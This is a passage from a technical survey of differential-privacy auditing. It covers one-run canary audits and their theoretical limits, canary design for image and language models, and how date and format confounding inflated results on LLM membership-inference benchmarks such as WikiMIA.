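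The proof also has a weakness when the auditor abstains. One step replaces each kept guess with one from an ideal channel, on the grounds that the replacement is at least as accurate. But the replacement has only the average accuracy of its channel, whereas the original was kept because it looked unusually reliable. The formula is still correct if each canary leaks separately, as in the Gaussian simulations. For a neural network, the formula is better treated as a model of the audit than as a guarantee.

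The CIFAR-10 results give some reason for caution. The table shows averages over five audits of DP-SGD with every step visible, using 1,000 canaries and 500 guesses.

| Proven ε | Steinke and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 4.56 |

At a proven ε of 2, the average lower bound exceeds the upper bound. At 95 percent confidence, even a single audit should rarely produce this result unless the training code has an error. Xiang and colleagues do not discuss it. The comparison also favors their method somewhat, because the older theorem performs poorly when the auditor guesses on half of the canaries. With 250 guesses instead of 500, the bounds at ε = 8 were 1.46 and 3.59.

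### Using the scores themselves

All of these methods reduce each canary's score to a guess, which discards information about how high the score was. Agrawal and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of the scores, using an audit with access to every training step. As in Steinke and colleagues' white-box audit, each score is a sum over the training run. The sum contains only noise if the canary was left out, plus a contribution from each batch containing the canary if it was included.

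Each canary's score is a sum of thousands of small random contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian. When the scores are divided by √T, where T is the number of steps, those of excluded canaries have mean 0 and standard deviation s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each step. The scores of included canaries have mean √T · q · c and variance s² + q(1 − q)c², where q is the sampling rate and c is the clipping threshold. With 2,500 steps, a sampling rate of 8.2 percent and s = 2.62c, the two means are 1.56s apart.

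Because the program may be faulty, the auditor estimates both means and both variances from the scores instead of relying on these theoretical values. The auditor then finds all the combinations compatible with the data at 95 percent confidence and reports the smallest ε among them. This method doesn't use a threshold, so there is no selection bias from choosing one.

At a proven ε of 8, with 5,000 canaries, this method gave a bound of 6.65, twice that of Steinke and colleagues' theorem. Across all tested values of ε, the bounds were between 63 and 84 percent of the proven value. With 100 canaries, they were higher than the bounds that the guess-based methods obtained with almost 2,500. The difference matters for finding bugs, as shown by the same planted errors that Steinke and colleagues' audit missed. The code claimed ε = 8 in every case.

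| Planted error | True ε | Whole-curve test | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 22.0 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as assumed | 12.1 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Examples sampled at twice the assumed rate | 18.9 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The whole-curve test catches two of the three errors, and the Gaussian fit catches all three. These errors change the means and variances of the scores but leave their distributions Gaussian, as the fit assumes. An error that changed the shape of the distributions could make the fit unreliable.

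The confidence level holds only if the scores are independent draws from two Gaussian distributions. That requires ordinary training images to have no effect in the canary's direction, and each canary's gradient to have the full clipped length at every step. Single-coordinate canaries meet the second condition by design. To check the first, Agrawal and colleagues compared real scores with 500 simulations that contained no ordinary images. The distributions matched except in the extreme tails, where there were too few scores to judge. But ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on those tails, and 5,000 canaries are too few to measure directly what happens once in 100,000 cases. The central limit theorem gives a good reason to expect Gaussian tails in DP-SGD, and the estimated approximation error in their settings is far smaller than δ. There is no comparable argument for the losses of a final model.

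### Better scores from the final model

For an auditor who sees only the final model, a poor attack is often a bigger problem than a loose theorem. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni et al., 2025) therefore improves the attack's scores and keeps the existing theorems. A plain loss score ignores how difficult each image is, and the paper addresses this without training additional copies of the audited model.

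Their method trains a second network on 10,000 to 20,000 images that the audited model never saw. For each image, this network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the audited model's confidence in the correct label. The auditor then compares the model's actual confidence on each canary with this prediction. An easy image now gets a high score only if the model is more confident about it than predicted, which suggests that the model trained on it.

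Liu and colleagues tested these scores on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, using ordinary images with correct labels as canaries. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Training images | Canaries | Theorem | Plain score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47,500 | 5,000 | Steinke and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 47,500 | 5,000 | Whole curve | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | Steinke and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.15 |
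| 20,000 | 40,000 | Whole curve | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Steinke and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Whole curve | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The adjusted scores raised the bound in most settings and nearly tripled it in some, but no average for either theorem exceeded 0.5. Neither theorem gave consistently higher bounds, although Mahloujifar and colleagues had reported higher bounds with the whole curve in their audits of final models. Liu and colleagues also tried every multiple of 10 as the number of guesses and reported the highest bound for each run, which can inflate the bounds. At such low values, the inflation could be as large as the improvement, so these small differences are hard to interpret.

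## What a single run cannot reveal

A One-Run audit can miss a severe leak even if the auditor makes the best possible guesses about any number of canaries. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, worked out how accurate those guesses can be. They found that the main obstacle is interference, in which the effects of different canaries on the model obscure one another. Better canaries can reduce interference, but results on privately trained models have been mixed so far.

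### Algorithms that leak and still pass

Multi-Run audits have no such limit. For any algorithm, there is a pair of datasets for which the lower bound approaches the true ε as the number of runs grows. Keinan and colleagues describe three algorithms with infinite ε for which a One-Run audit detects almost no privacy loss. They assume δ = 0 and argue that a small positive δ can only widen the gap.

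The "Name and Shame" algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. With 1,000 canaries, the auditor learns for certain that one was included and can only guess at random about the other 999. A single correct guess proves little, because anyone has a 50 percent chance of making one.

The "All or Nothing" algorithm publishes the whole dataset with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1 percent, a single-run audit will find no leak 99 times out of 100. Any method that runs the algorithm only a few times is also likely to miss the leak.

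The third algorithm, an extreme case of interference, publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Suppose there are three canaries, A, B and C, and the answer is "odd". Then either one or all three were included, which gives four equally likely cases. A was included in two of them, so the auditor has learned nothing about A, and the same is true of B and C. But someone who already knows the coins for B and C can work out A's coin. DP requires protection even against someone with that knowledge, so ε is infinite, although the auditor does no better than chance.

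A program that publishes the exact number of included canaries is more realistic and almost as hard to audit. Suppose it reports 520 out of 1,000. Each canary was then included with probability 52 percent, so the auditor does best by guessing "member" every time, which gets 520 right. Fair coin flips would do at least as well 11 percent of the time, so the audit certifies only ε ≥ 0. Abstaining doesn't help because the auditor is equally unsure about every canary. Keinan and colleagues prove that the expected accuracy with n canaries is at most ½ + 1/(2√n), so adding canaries makes this audit worse.

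DP limits what any output can reveal about any record, even to an attacker who knows all the others. A One-Run audit instead measures what a typical output reveals about many records at once to an attacker who knows none of the coin flips that decided membership. Few real attackers know every other record, so a low audit result may be a fairly good estimate of how well they could infer membership. It is much weaker evidence that the DP guarantee holds, and Keinan and colleagues warn against using audits as a "fig leaf" for algorithms with poor privacy.

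### The condition for a tight audit

For each canary i, Keinan and colleagues use the log-likelihood ratio between "member" and "non-member", treating the other coins as unknown:

ℓ_i = ln( Pr[output | canary i included] / Pr[output | canary i excluded] ).

The sign of ℓ_i gives the best guess for canary i, and a larger |ℓ_i| makes that guess more reliable. An auditor who has to make k guesses therefore maximizes expected accuracy by guessing on the k canaries with the largest |ℓ_i|.

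The audit is tight exactly when, for every ε′ below the true ε, the number of canaries with |ℓ_i| ≥ ε′ grows without limit as the auditor adds canaries. These canaries can be a shrinking fraction of the total. Algorithms that process each record separately always meet this condition, because even if a revealing output is rare for any one canary, it will occur for many canaries in a large enough set.

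Only some algorithms that add records together meet it. Suppose a program divides n canaries into sets of s and publishes the number included in each set. A count of 0 or s reveals every coin flip in the set, which happens with probability 1/2^(s−1). The expected number of canaries exposed is therefore n/2^(s−1), which is half of them for sets of two and 1 in 512 for sets of ten. Keinan and colleagues prove that the audit is tight if and only if s grows more slowly than the logarithm of n.

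DP-SGD resembles this program because it adds up gradients before adding noise. The single-coordinate canaries in white-box audits correspond to sets of one, which is why they work so well. An auditor who can insert only images or text cannot control the gradients in this way.

### Training as a noisy channel

Keinan and colleagues took the term "interference" from *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025), which treats each coin flip as one bit of a message, the training run as a noisy channel, and the membership inference attack as the receiver's attempt to decode it. If the algorithm is private, the channel is too noisy for the receiver to recover the bits reliably.

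Mutual information measures how much a guess reveals about a coin, from 0 bits for a random guess to 1 bit for a perfect one. If the algorithm has trade-off curve f, the mutual information for each canary is at most

max over x of [ h( (f(x) + 1 − x)/2 ) − ½ · h(f(x)) − ½ · h(x) ],

where h(x) = −x · log₂ x − (1 − x) · log₂(1 − x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For Gaussian DP with μ = 1, the limit is about 0.11 bits, which means that at least 31 percent of guesses must be wrong on average. An auditor who observes a significantly lower error rate can reject the claimed curve.

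The significance calculation assumes that errors on different canaries are independent, which is true if each canary has its own channel. When canaries interfere, the guess about one also depends on the coin flips for others. Xiang and colleagues prove that this interference prevents any attack from reaching the minimum error rate, so the bound stays below the true ε no matter how many canaries the auditor uses.

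They conclude that an audit with n canaries can work in one run only if n is large enough for a confident estimate and the algorithm draws at least n independent noise values. A program that publishes 10,000 separately noised totals can support up to 10,000 canaries. If a program publishes only one noisy total, the auditor has to run it many times.

Single-run auditing was nearly tight for plain Gaussian noise, but not for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 single-coordinate canaries. Yet DP-SGD seems well suited to a single run, because it draws a noise value for every parameter at every step. The canaries barely interfere with each other, so something else must explain much of the gap. One candidate is randomness that the attacker cannot see, such as which examples entered each batch.

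### Where the two accounts seem to conflict

Xiang and colleagues report nearly tight audits of algorithms for which Keinan and colleagues sometimes calculate a large gap. An example with Laplace noise, a standard type of noise for pure DP, shows that both can be right. Suppose an algorithm publishes each coin with separate Laplace noise and has ε = 4. An auditor who guesses every coin will be right with probability 1 − ½e^(−ε/2), or 93 percent. Keinan and colleagues convert this accuracy with the general formula for pure DP, ln(0.93/0.07), and get about 2.6. Xiang and colleagues instead find the amount of Laplace noise that would produce 93 percent accuracy, which is the amount that gives ε = 4.

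The second calculation is tighter because it assumes the auditor knows the shape of the noise. Without that assumption, the auditor can still get close to 4 by abstaining except on the published values that are as revealing as ε = 4 permits. About half of the values qualify, and guesses based on them are right 98 percent of the time. Other claims of tight One-Run audits also concern algorithms that add separate noise to each canary, so they do not contradict the limits for algorithms that mix canaries. The theorem of Keinan and colleagues is also consistent with the gap that Steinke and colleagues found for Gaussian noise, because with δ = 0 such noise has no finite ε for the bound to approach.

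The two papers also differ on how many canaries to insert. Xiang and colleagues state that inserting more canaries than there are coordinates gives worse results. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps, no ordinary data and a proven ε of 2. Putting eight canaries on each coordinate instead of one raised the average bound from 0.49 to 0.62.

The difference is whether the auditor may abstain. If the auditor has to guess every coin flip, as Xiang and colleagues assume, making canaries share coordinates raises the average error rate. The auditor in the simulation made only 100 guesses, so it could pick the canaries with the most extreme scores, and a pool of 8,000 contains more of those than a pool of 1,000. If the pool grows too large, interference between canaries outweighs this advantage. Sharing coordinates is probably most useful for small models, since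 a network with millions of parameters has plenty of unused ones.

### Revealing coins during the audit

Interference arises because the auditor does not know the other coins, but revealing them all before each guess would make the audit invalid, even though the attacker in the definition of DP has that knowledge. Suppose an algorithm publishes whether the number of included canaries is odd or even, and the published answer is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1, an auditor who knows all the other coins gets every guess right in 73 percent of runs and every guess wrong in the rest. A thousand correct guesses would certify ε ≥ 5.8, so the audit would falsely report a violation in most runs.

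Keinan and colleagues instead let the auditor guess one coin at a time and reveal each coin after its guess. This version is valid for pure DP because the proof by Steinke and colleagues already limits the accuracy of each guess for someone who knows the earlier coins. The auditor can also choose the order in which to guess the coins.

For the program that publishes counts for sets of ten, this raises the expected number of guesses made with certainty from about 0.02 to 2 per set. (Keinan and colleagues give the first figure as 0.002, but they count a fully revealed set as one guess instead of ten.) In a simulation of a single DP-SGD step, the ordinary bound began to fall when more than five canaries shared a coordinate, while the adaptive bound kept rising. Keinan and colleagues leave the design of adaptive attacks on realistic models to future work.

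### Images that interfere less

Black-box auditors cannot give each canary its own coordinate, so they need images that a model memorizes separately. If two canaries look alike and have the same label, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. The auditor may then guess "member" for an image that was left out of training.

*Detectability without Interference* derives a way to avoid this from linear regression. Let X be the matrix of ordinary training inputs, and let x₁ and x₂ be the inputs of two canaries. Adding the first canary changes the loss on the second by an amount proportional to

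x₁ᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x₂.

If this product is zero, the first canary has no effect on the second. The last layer of a neural network is also a linear model, whose inputs are the representations the earlier layers compute. The paper's method, IBIS, therefore looks for canaries whose representations are nearly orthogonal.

IBIS first selects as canaries training images whose presence strongly affects their own loss but has little effect on the loss of the other canaries. It then adjusts the pixels to make each canary easier to detect, while penalizing overlap between their representations. To measure interference, the researchers trained models with different subsets of the other canaries and recorded how much a canary's effect on its own score varied. The penalty reduced this variation about tenfold. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the true positive rate rose from 11 to 31 percent.

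The metagradient method also optimizes canaries, but it has no term that discourages interference. It retrains the model with a random subset of canaries at every update, which took 96 to 120 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.2 hours for IBIS. The table compares 1,000 canaries of each kind in CIFAR-10 models, with results averaged over 15 runs.

| Canaries | TPR at 5% FPR, no DP | Bound at proven ε = 10 | Bound at proven ε = 4 |
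|---|---|---|---|
| IBIS | 31% | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Metagradient | 15% | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Mislabeled images | 22% | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary images | 5% | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Without DP, IBIS canaries have a clear lead, partly because they were tailored to the audited model. That model was trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and IBIS canaries made without this step reached only 21 percent. With DP-SGD, the two optimized kinds of canary scored too similarly to tell apart. At ε = 4, even ordinary images scored about as well as IBIS canaries, so these results are no evidence that reducing interference helps when the noise is strong.

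Canary design also makes little difference when a model memorizes heavily. IBIS canaries and simple mislabeled images both had a TPR of 100 percent when the model was trained without cropping, flipping or a form of weight averaging.

A Multi-Run audit of the same kind of unprotected model reached a TPR of 72 percent with a single optimized canary. It needed 1,288 training runs and about 170 GPU hours, compared with 1.3 hours for IBIS, including the design of the canaries. The two TPRs are not strictly comparable, because the Multi-Run audit tests one canary across many models, while IBIS tests many canaries in one model.

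### Random noise as canaries

*UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) avoids similar canaries by using random noise as the inputs and giving each input a random label. A model cannot predict one label from the others, so it has to memorize each one individually. Liu and Xiong found that when they used ordinary CIFAR-10 images as canaries instead, the bound fell as they added more.

They also changed the scoring to account for some canaries being easier to learn than others. In UniAud, the model trains on every canary, and the auditor later compares its loss on the training label with its loss on a fresh random label for the same input. A coin flip decides which of the two labels to test, and the auditor guesses whether it was the one used in training. Choosing the training labels at random replaces leaving some canaries out.

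The two possible datasets differ in one label, so the resulting bound applies to replacing an example. Comparing it with a proven ε for adding or removing an example could produce a false alarm.

Liu and Xiong report that UniAud matches the best black-box Multi-Run audits on image and language tasks with about a thousandth of the training runs. They report that earlier black-box One-Run audits gave bounds of about 1.3 for a proven ε of 4. However, the model UniAud audits is trained only on noise and has no other use. Auditing it can expose errors in the training software, but does not measure how much a model trained on real records leaks.

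Liu and Xiong propose a variant called UniAud++ for models that need to stay accurate. It adds a distinctive pattern to some of the real training examples and gives the model a second output layer, which learns to match each pattern with a random tag. The original output layer learns the normal task, so the canaries no longer need wrong labels, which would make the model less accurate. Liu and Xiong report only a slight loss of accuracy compared with ordinary private training.

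### Canaries for language models

Text canaries must be unusual enough to detect but ordinary enough for the model to learn. The second requirement matters because developers often fine-tune language models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A model with so few trainable parameters may fail to memorize a string of random words.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generated canaries with a language model set to a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. The text is strange but usually keeps its grammar and general meaning. They tested these canaries by fine-tuning Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. The auditor needs to know only the general format of the private data, and can read the canaries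 or insert several copies without exposing anyone.

Panda and colleagues (2025) used a pair of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, as a canary. Each token occurs once in the fine-tuning data, but the two never occur next to each other. In their comparison, Mitchell and colleagues repeated such a pair 30 times to make a 60-token canary. They argue that real users would never write such text, which makes an attack on it less realistic.

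Mitchell and colleagues report that, with LoRA, high-temperature canaries were significantly easier to detect and reconstruct than earlier kinds. The best amount of randomness increased with the number of parameters LoRA trained. It was lower for reconstruction, in which the attacker has to reproduce the end of a canary from its beginning, than for membership inference.

The same canaries can test synthetic text, which some organizations release in place of the private data or the model. The auditor fine-tunes a second model on the synthetic text and checks whether the second model assigns higher probabilities to canaries the original model trained on. This can detect small changes in word choice spread across the synthetic text, even if no canary appears word for word.

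Their main results are estimates of μ for models trained without DP, not certified lower bounds. They inserted 3,000 canaries, kept another 3,000 out, and reported the highest μ over a range of thresholds, which can inflate the result. They also had no Gaussian noise to justify converting the error rates into μ. Even perfect separation of the two groups would give a μ of 7.17, because the number of canaries and the smoothing of the error rates limit the estimate. The figures are therefore better for comparing kinds of canary than for measuring how private a model is.

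## Why membership must be assigned by chance

When membership is assigned at random, an attack can infer it only from the model. Otherwise, an attack can succeed by detecting differences in date, source or format between members and non-members, and the standard formulas will then give a positive privacy loss even for a model that leaks nothing. This problem occurred repeatedly in research on large language models in 2023 and 2024.

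### What the proofs require

In a Multi-Run audit, an example's content cannot explain a difference between the models trained with it and those trained without it, because the example is the same in both cases. A One-Run auditor has to compare some canaries with others. The proof by Steinke and colleagues makes this comparison valid under three conditions:

1. The auditor knows each canary's probability of inclusion.
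2. That probability does not depend on the canary's content.
3. The inclusion of each canary is independent of the inclusion of the others.

Fair coin flips satisfy all three. The proof assumes nothing about the canaries, which may be strange, similar to one another or from unrelated sources. It treats them as fixed, so its probabilities come only from the coins and the training algorithm. The coins may happen to put more old texts than new ones among the members, but the binomial limit on correct guesses already allows for this.

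The coins can also be unfair, because Steinke and colleagues' theorem has a general version for any known probability of inclusion, p. With δ = 0, a "member" guess is right with probability at most

p · e^ε / (p · e^ε + 1 − p),

and a "non-member" guess with probability at most

(1 − p) · e^ε / ((1 − p) · e^ε + p).

For p = 0.9 and ε = 1, these limits are 96 percent for "member" guesses and 23 percent for "non-member" guesses. An auditor who made many "non-member" guesses and got 40 percent right would have strong evidence against ε = 1, even though most of the guesses were wrong.

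A mistake about p can invalidate the audit. Suppose p is 0.9 but the auditor believes it is 0.5. Guessing "member" for all 1,000 canaries would be correct about 900 times, which the formula for fair coins converts into ε ≥ 2. The auditor would get the same result from a model that ignored its training data.

Dependence between canaries can be even more misleading. Suppose the auditor flips one coin to decide whether to include all 1,000 canaries or none of them. Someone who guesses "member" every time will be right about all 1,000 in half of such audits, and the auditor will then certify ε ≥ 5.8 even if the model's true ε is 0.

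The proof handles one coin at a time, so each canary could have its own value of p. A canary's content may therefore influence whether it is included, as long as the auditor knows the resulting probability for every canary. Auditors know these probabilities when they assign membership themselves, but usually not when they find members and non-members after training.

### The comparison with clinical trials

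*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis et al., 2026) describes the purpose of an audit as establishing causality. The auditor wants to show that a model behaves a certain way because it trained on particular data. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a drug. If doctors give the drug mostly to young patients, those patients may recover faster because of their age. When a coin flip determines who gets the drug, age no longer predicts treatment, and neither does any other characteristic, including those nobody recorded.

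In an audit, including an example in the training data corresponds to giving a patient a treatment, and the model's behavior on that example corresponds to the patient's recovery. A text's date can mislead an auditor just as a patient's age can mislead a doctor, a problem statisticians call confounding. Cebere and colleagues compare interventional audits to randomized trials, and audits of finished models to observational studies, in which researchers record who took a drug but don't assign it.

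Kalemaj and colleagues formalize the distinction by describing an audit as a game. A challenger starts with a dataset, draws some random bits and may use them to change the dataset before training. The attacker then receives the model and some further information, and tries to guess the bits. The game is observational if the model is trained on the original dataset, and interventional if the challenger changes it. In a One-Run audit, the bits are the coin flips, and the challenger removes every canary whose coin came up tails.

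An observational audit must rely on assumptions about where the data came from, as Kalemaj and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the auditor might assume that members and non-members come from the same distribution. A test may show that this assumption is false, but it cannot prove it true.

### How content and model combine

The effect of confounding on an audit can be written exactly. Let x be the content of an example, let S be +1 if the example is a member and −1 if it is not, and let θ be the trained model. The propensity score π(x) is the probability that the example is a member, given only its content. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership after seeing the model are

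Pr[S = +1 | x, θ] / Pr[S = −1 | x, θ] = π(x) / (1 − π(x)) · Pr[θ | x, S = +1] / Pr[θ | x, S = −1].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of membership = ln( π(x) / (1 − π(x)) ) + ln( Pr[θ | x, S = +1] / Pr[θ | x, S = −1] ).

The first term is the evidence in the example itself. Someone who has never seen the model can use this evidence, and DP does not limit it. The second term is the evidence that the model adds. It lies between −ε and ε if training satisfies pure DP and the other examples' membership is independent of this one's.

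When a fair coin decides membership, π(x) is ½ for every example and the content term is ln 1 = 0. All the evidence then comes from the model, so the auditor can attribute the attack's success to ε.

Suppose that π(x) = 0.8 for some group of examples. The content term is ln 4, or about 1.39, and guessing "member" is right 80 percent of the time without consulting the model. A model with ε = 1 could raise this to 92 percent. An auditor who assumed fair coins would convert 92 percent into ε ≈ 2.39, the sum of the content term and the model's ε of 1.

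### An audit of a model that ignores its data

Cebere and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and always produces the same output, so its true ε is 0. The auditor's known members are books published before 2020, and the known non-members are books published after 2023.

Suppose there are 500 older books and 500 newer ones. Of the newer books, 300 mention a year after 2020, while none of the older ones do. An attacker guesses "non-member" for those 300 books and "member" for the other 700. All 300 "non-member" guesses are right, and so are 500 of the "member" guesses, which makes 800 out of 1,000. For this result, Steinke and colleagues' formula gives ε ≥ 1.25 at 95 percent confidence.

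Of the 700 books that mention no recent year, 500 are members and 200 are not, so the text alone gives a log-odds of ln 2.5, or about 0.92. For the other 300 books, the text alone shows that they are non-members. The model adds nothing to the log-odds for any book, but the audit wrongly attributes the attack's entire success to the model.

A larger sample would make the result worse. With 100,000 books in the same proportions, the audit would report ε ≥ 1.37. An attacker who read the publication date in each of the original 1,000 books would guess every book's membership correctly, and the audit would report ε ≥ 5.8.

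Attacks that query the model can fail in the same way. Suppose the procedure discards the books and always returns a language model trained on other texts in 2019. Its loss will tend to be higher on the newer books because they contain unfamiliar names and events. The auditor will see a lower loss on the members, which are older, than on the non-members. This is the usual sign of memorization, but the model never trained on any of these books.

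If the auditor had flipped a coin for each of the 1,000 books, about half of the newer ones would have been members. Guessing by date or by loss would then have been right about half the time.

### When members and non-members do not overlap

An auditor might try to subtract the effect of the dates. Cebere and colleagues prove that this cannot work in general if the two groups do not overlap, meaning that no example could have come from both. In terms of the books, their proof compares two programs that answer questions about individual books:

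- Program A answers "yes" for any book published before 2020 and "no" for any later book.
- Program B answers "yes" for any book published before 2020, and also for any later book in its training data.

Suppose program A ignores its training data, so its ε is 0, while program B reveals with certainty whether a newer book was in its data, so it has no finite ε. If the training data contain only older books, the two programs give the same answer to every question.

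A valid audit with 95 percent confidence rejects a true privacy claim about program A at most 5 percent of the time. Program B gives the auditor identical evidence, so the audit also rejects the same claim about B at most 5 percent of the time. This is true for every ε the auditor might test. More books, a stronger attack or better statistics would not help, because the evidence from the two programs would still be identical.

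In this example, Program B reveals nothing about the books it actually trained on. DP still classifies B as leaky because the DP guarantee covers every possible dataset. A One-Run auditor could easily detect the leak by including newer books at random, since B would output "yes" for the included ones and "no" for the rest.

The proof shows that every valid audit misses at least one leaky program, but it doesn't rule out detecting others. If a model reproduces several pages of someone's private diary, the diary's date is a poor explanation for the output. But to turn that output into a bound on ε, an auditor would need to know how likely the model was to produce those pages without having trained on them.

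In real datasets, the distributions of members and non-members may have almost no overlap. Pythia, a family of open language models, was trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes Enron emails. Earlier research on memorization compared these emails with non-member messages from a separate collection, the TREC spam corpus. Cebere and colleagues found that classifiers could tell the two collections apart with an AUC of about 0.98 without using the language model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An audit that ignored the difference between the collections would have reported a large privacy loss. After correcting for it, Cebere and colleagues could not certify any leakage.

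### Language-model benchmarks built after training

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model just to test an attack on it. In 2023, two groups therefore began collecting members and non-members for already released models. Shi and colleagues created WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates had probably seen the members and could not have seen the non-members. Shi and colleagues also created BookMIA, a similar benchmark for books. Meeus and colleagues used the same approach for books and research papers.

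The attacks seemed to work well. Shi and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B on WikiMIA and 0.88 for GPT-3 on BookMIA. Meeus and colleagues reported 0.86 for books and 0.68 for papers with OpenLLaMA. At least ten new attack methods followed, all tested on data of this kind.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, were the first to suggest that the dates explained much of this success. They tested five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's own training and test sets as members and non-members. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every type of text except GitHub code. They then tested the same models again with members still drawn from the Pile's Wikipedia articles, but with non-members drawn from Wikipedia articles written from August 2023 onward. On the largest model, the best attack's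 AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

A more direct test leaves out the model altogether. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate members from non-members using only word counts. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA. Most of the researchers had also worked on the 2023 study of books and papers, and they found the same flaw in their own data. On the papers from that study, word counts gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for the original attack on the model.

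The words most useful to the classifier were mostly years for WikiMIA and the research papers. For BookMIA, they included fragments of contractions such as "didn't", because the older and newer books followed different formatting conventions.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports similar tests on eight benchmarks. The "blind" attacks used dates, word counts or short lists of revealing phrases. Percentages in the table are true positive rates at the stated false positive rate (FPR).

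| Benchmark | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017 | Events after the start of 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books memorized by GPT-3 | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
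| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions | Captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
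| Gutenberg | Old books put online before February 2019 | Old books put online later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

A naive audit would convert these rates into large privacy losses, even though neither attack accessed a model. Ignoring sampling error, the blind attack on WikiMIA gives ε ≥ ln(0.947/0.05), or about 2.9, and the one on Gutenberg gives ε ≥ ln 55, or about 4.0.

Some of the comparisons in the table are less decisive than they look. The Gutenberg data and the month-against-month papers were not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt them, and differences as small as 2.5 against 2.7 percent mean little. On BookMIA, the classifier could recognize authors and characters it had seen in training. When no author appeared in both its training and test data, its AUC fell to 0.80, below the published attack's 0.88. The blind classifiers also learned from labeled examples of each benchmark,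 an advantage many of the published attacks lacked.

The benchmarks are still flawed. The text alone gives an AUC of 0.80, so nobody knows how much of an attack's 0.88 also came from the text. The attacks may have detected some real memorization, but we can't tell from these scores.

### Why careful matching failed

Researchers had tried to make the two groups alike in several benchmarks. For Gutenberg, Meeus and colleagues chose only books originally published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied them, had changed the text it adds to the front of each book. Links in the earlier files ended in ".htm" and links in the later ones in ".html". Using only the books' own text, Das and colleagues still identified 16.6 percent of members at an FPR of 1 percent. *SoK* removed the first and last tenth of every book, and word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89,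 partly because the books added later contained fewer racial slurs.

LAION-MI shows why it is not enough for two groups to be similar on average. Its creators translated foreign captions into English, then kept those that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the members. Das and colleagues looked for rare characters and found that about 0.3 percent of the member captions contained a non-breaking space, which the translation program never produced. Audits often rely on a few very confident guesses, so a rare clue like this can distort the result more than a small difference in average wording.

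Shortening the time gap helps but may not remove the problem. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

Even a random split can lose its value if researchers filter it afterward. Duan and colleagues noticed that many non-members in the Pile share passages with the training data, such as common quotations and standard phrases. As an experiment, they kept only non-members with at most 20 percent of their seven-word sequences in the training data. On medical papers, the AUC of a simple loss attack rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Meeus and colleagues later got 0.78 on this filtered data with a classifier that used only word counts and not the model, because the filter had selected unusual documents. Duan and colleagues had warned against using such a filter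 to build benchmarks.

### What attacks find when membership is random

Meeus and colleagues repeated eleven attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used the Pile's random split with a milder filter and left out the GitHub code because even this filter had created a detectable difference there. No attack had an AUC above 0.54 on any of the six types of text. Five of the attacks came from recent papers that had reported clear improvements over older methods.

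These low scores are weak evidence that language models do not memorize. Duan and colleagues point out that developers train these models on billions or trillions of tokens, usually in about one pass, and that attacks work better on models trained with more passes over their data. Members and non-members also share passages, which makes them harder to tell apart.

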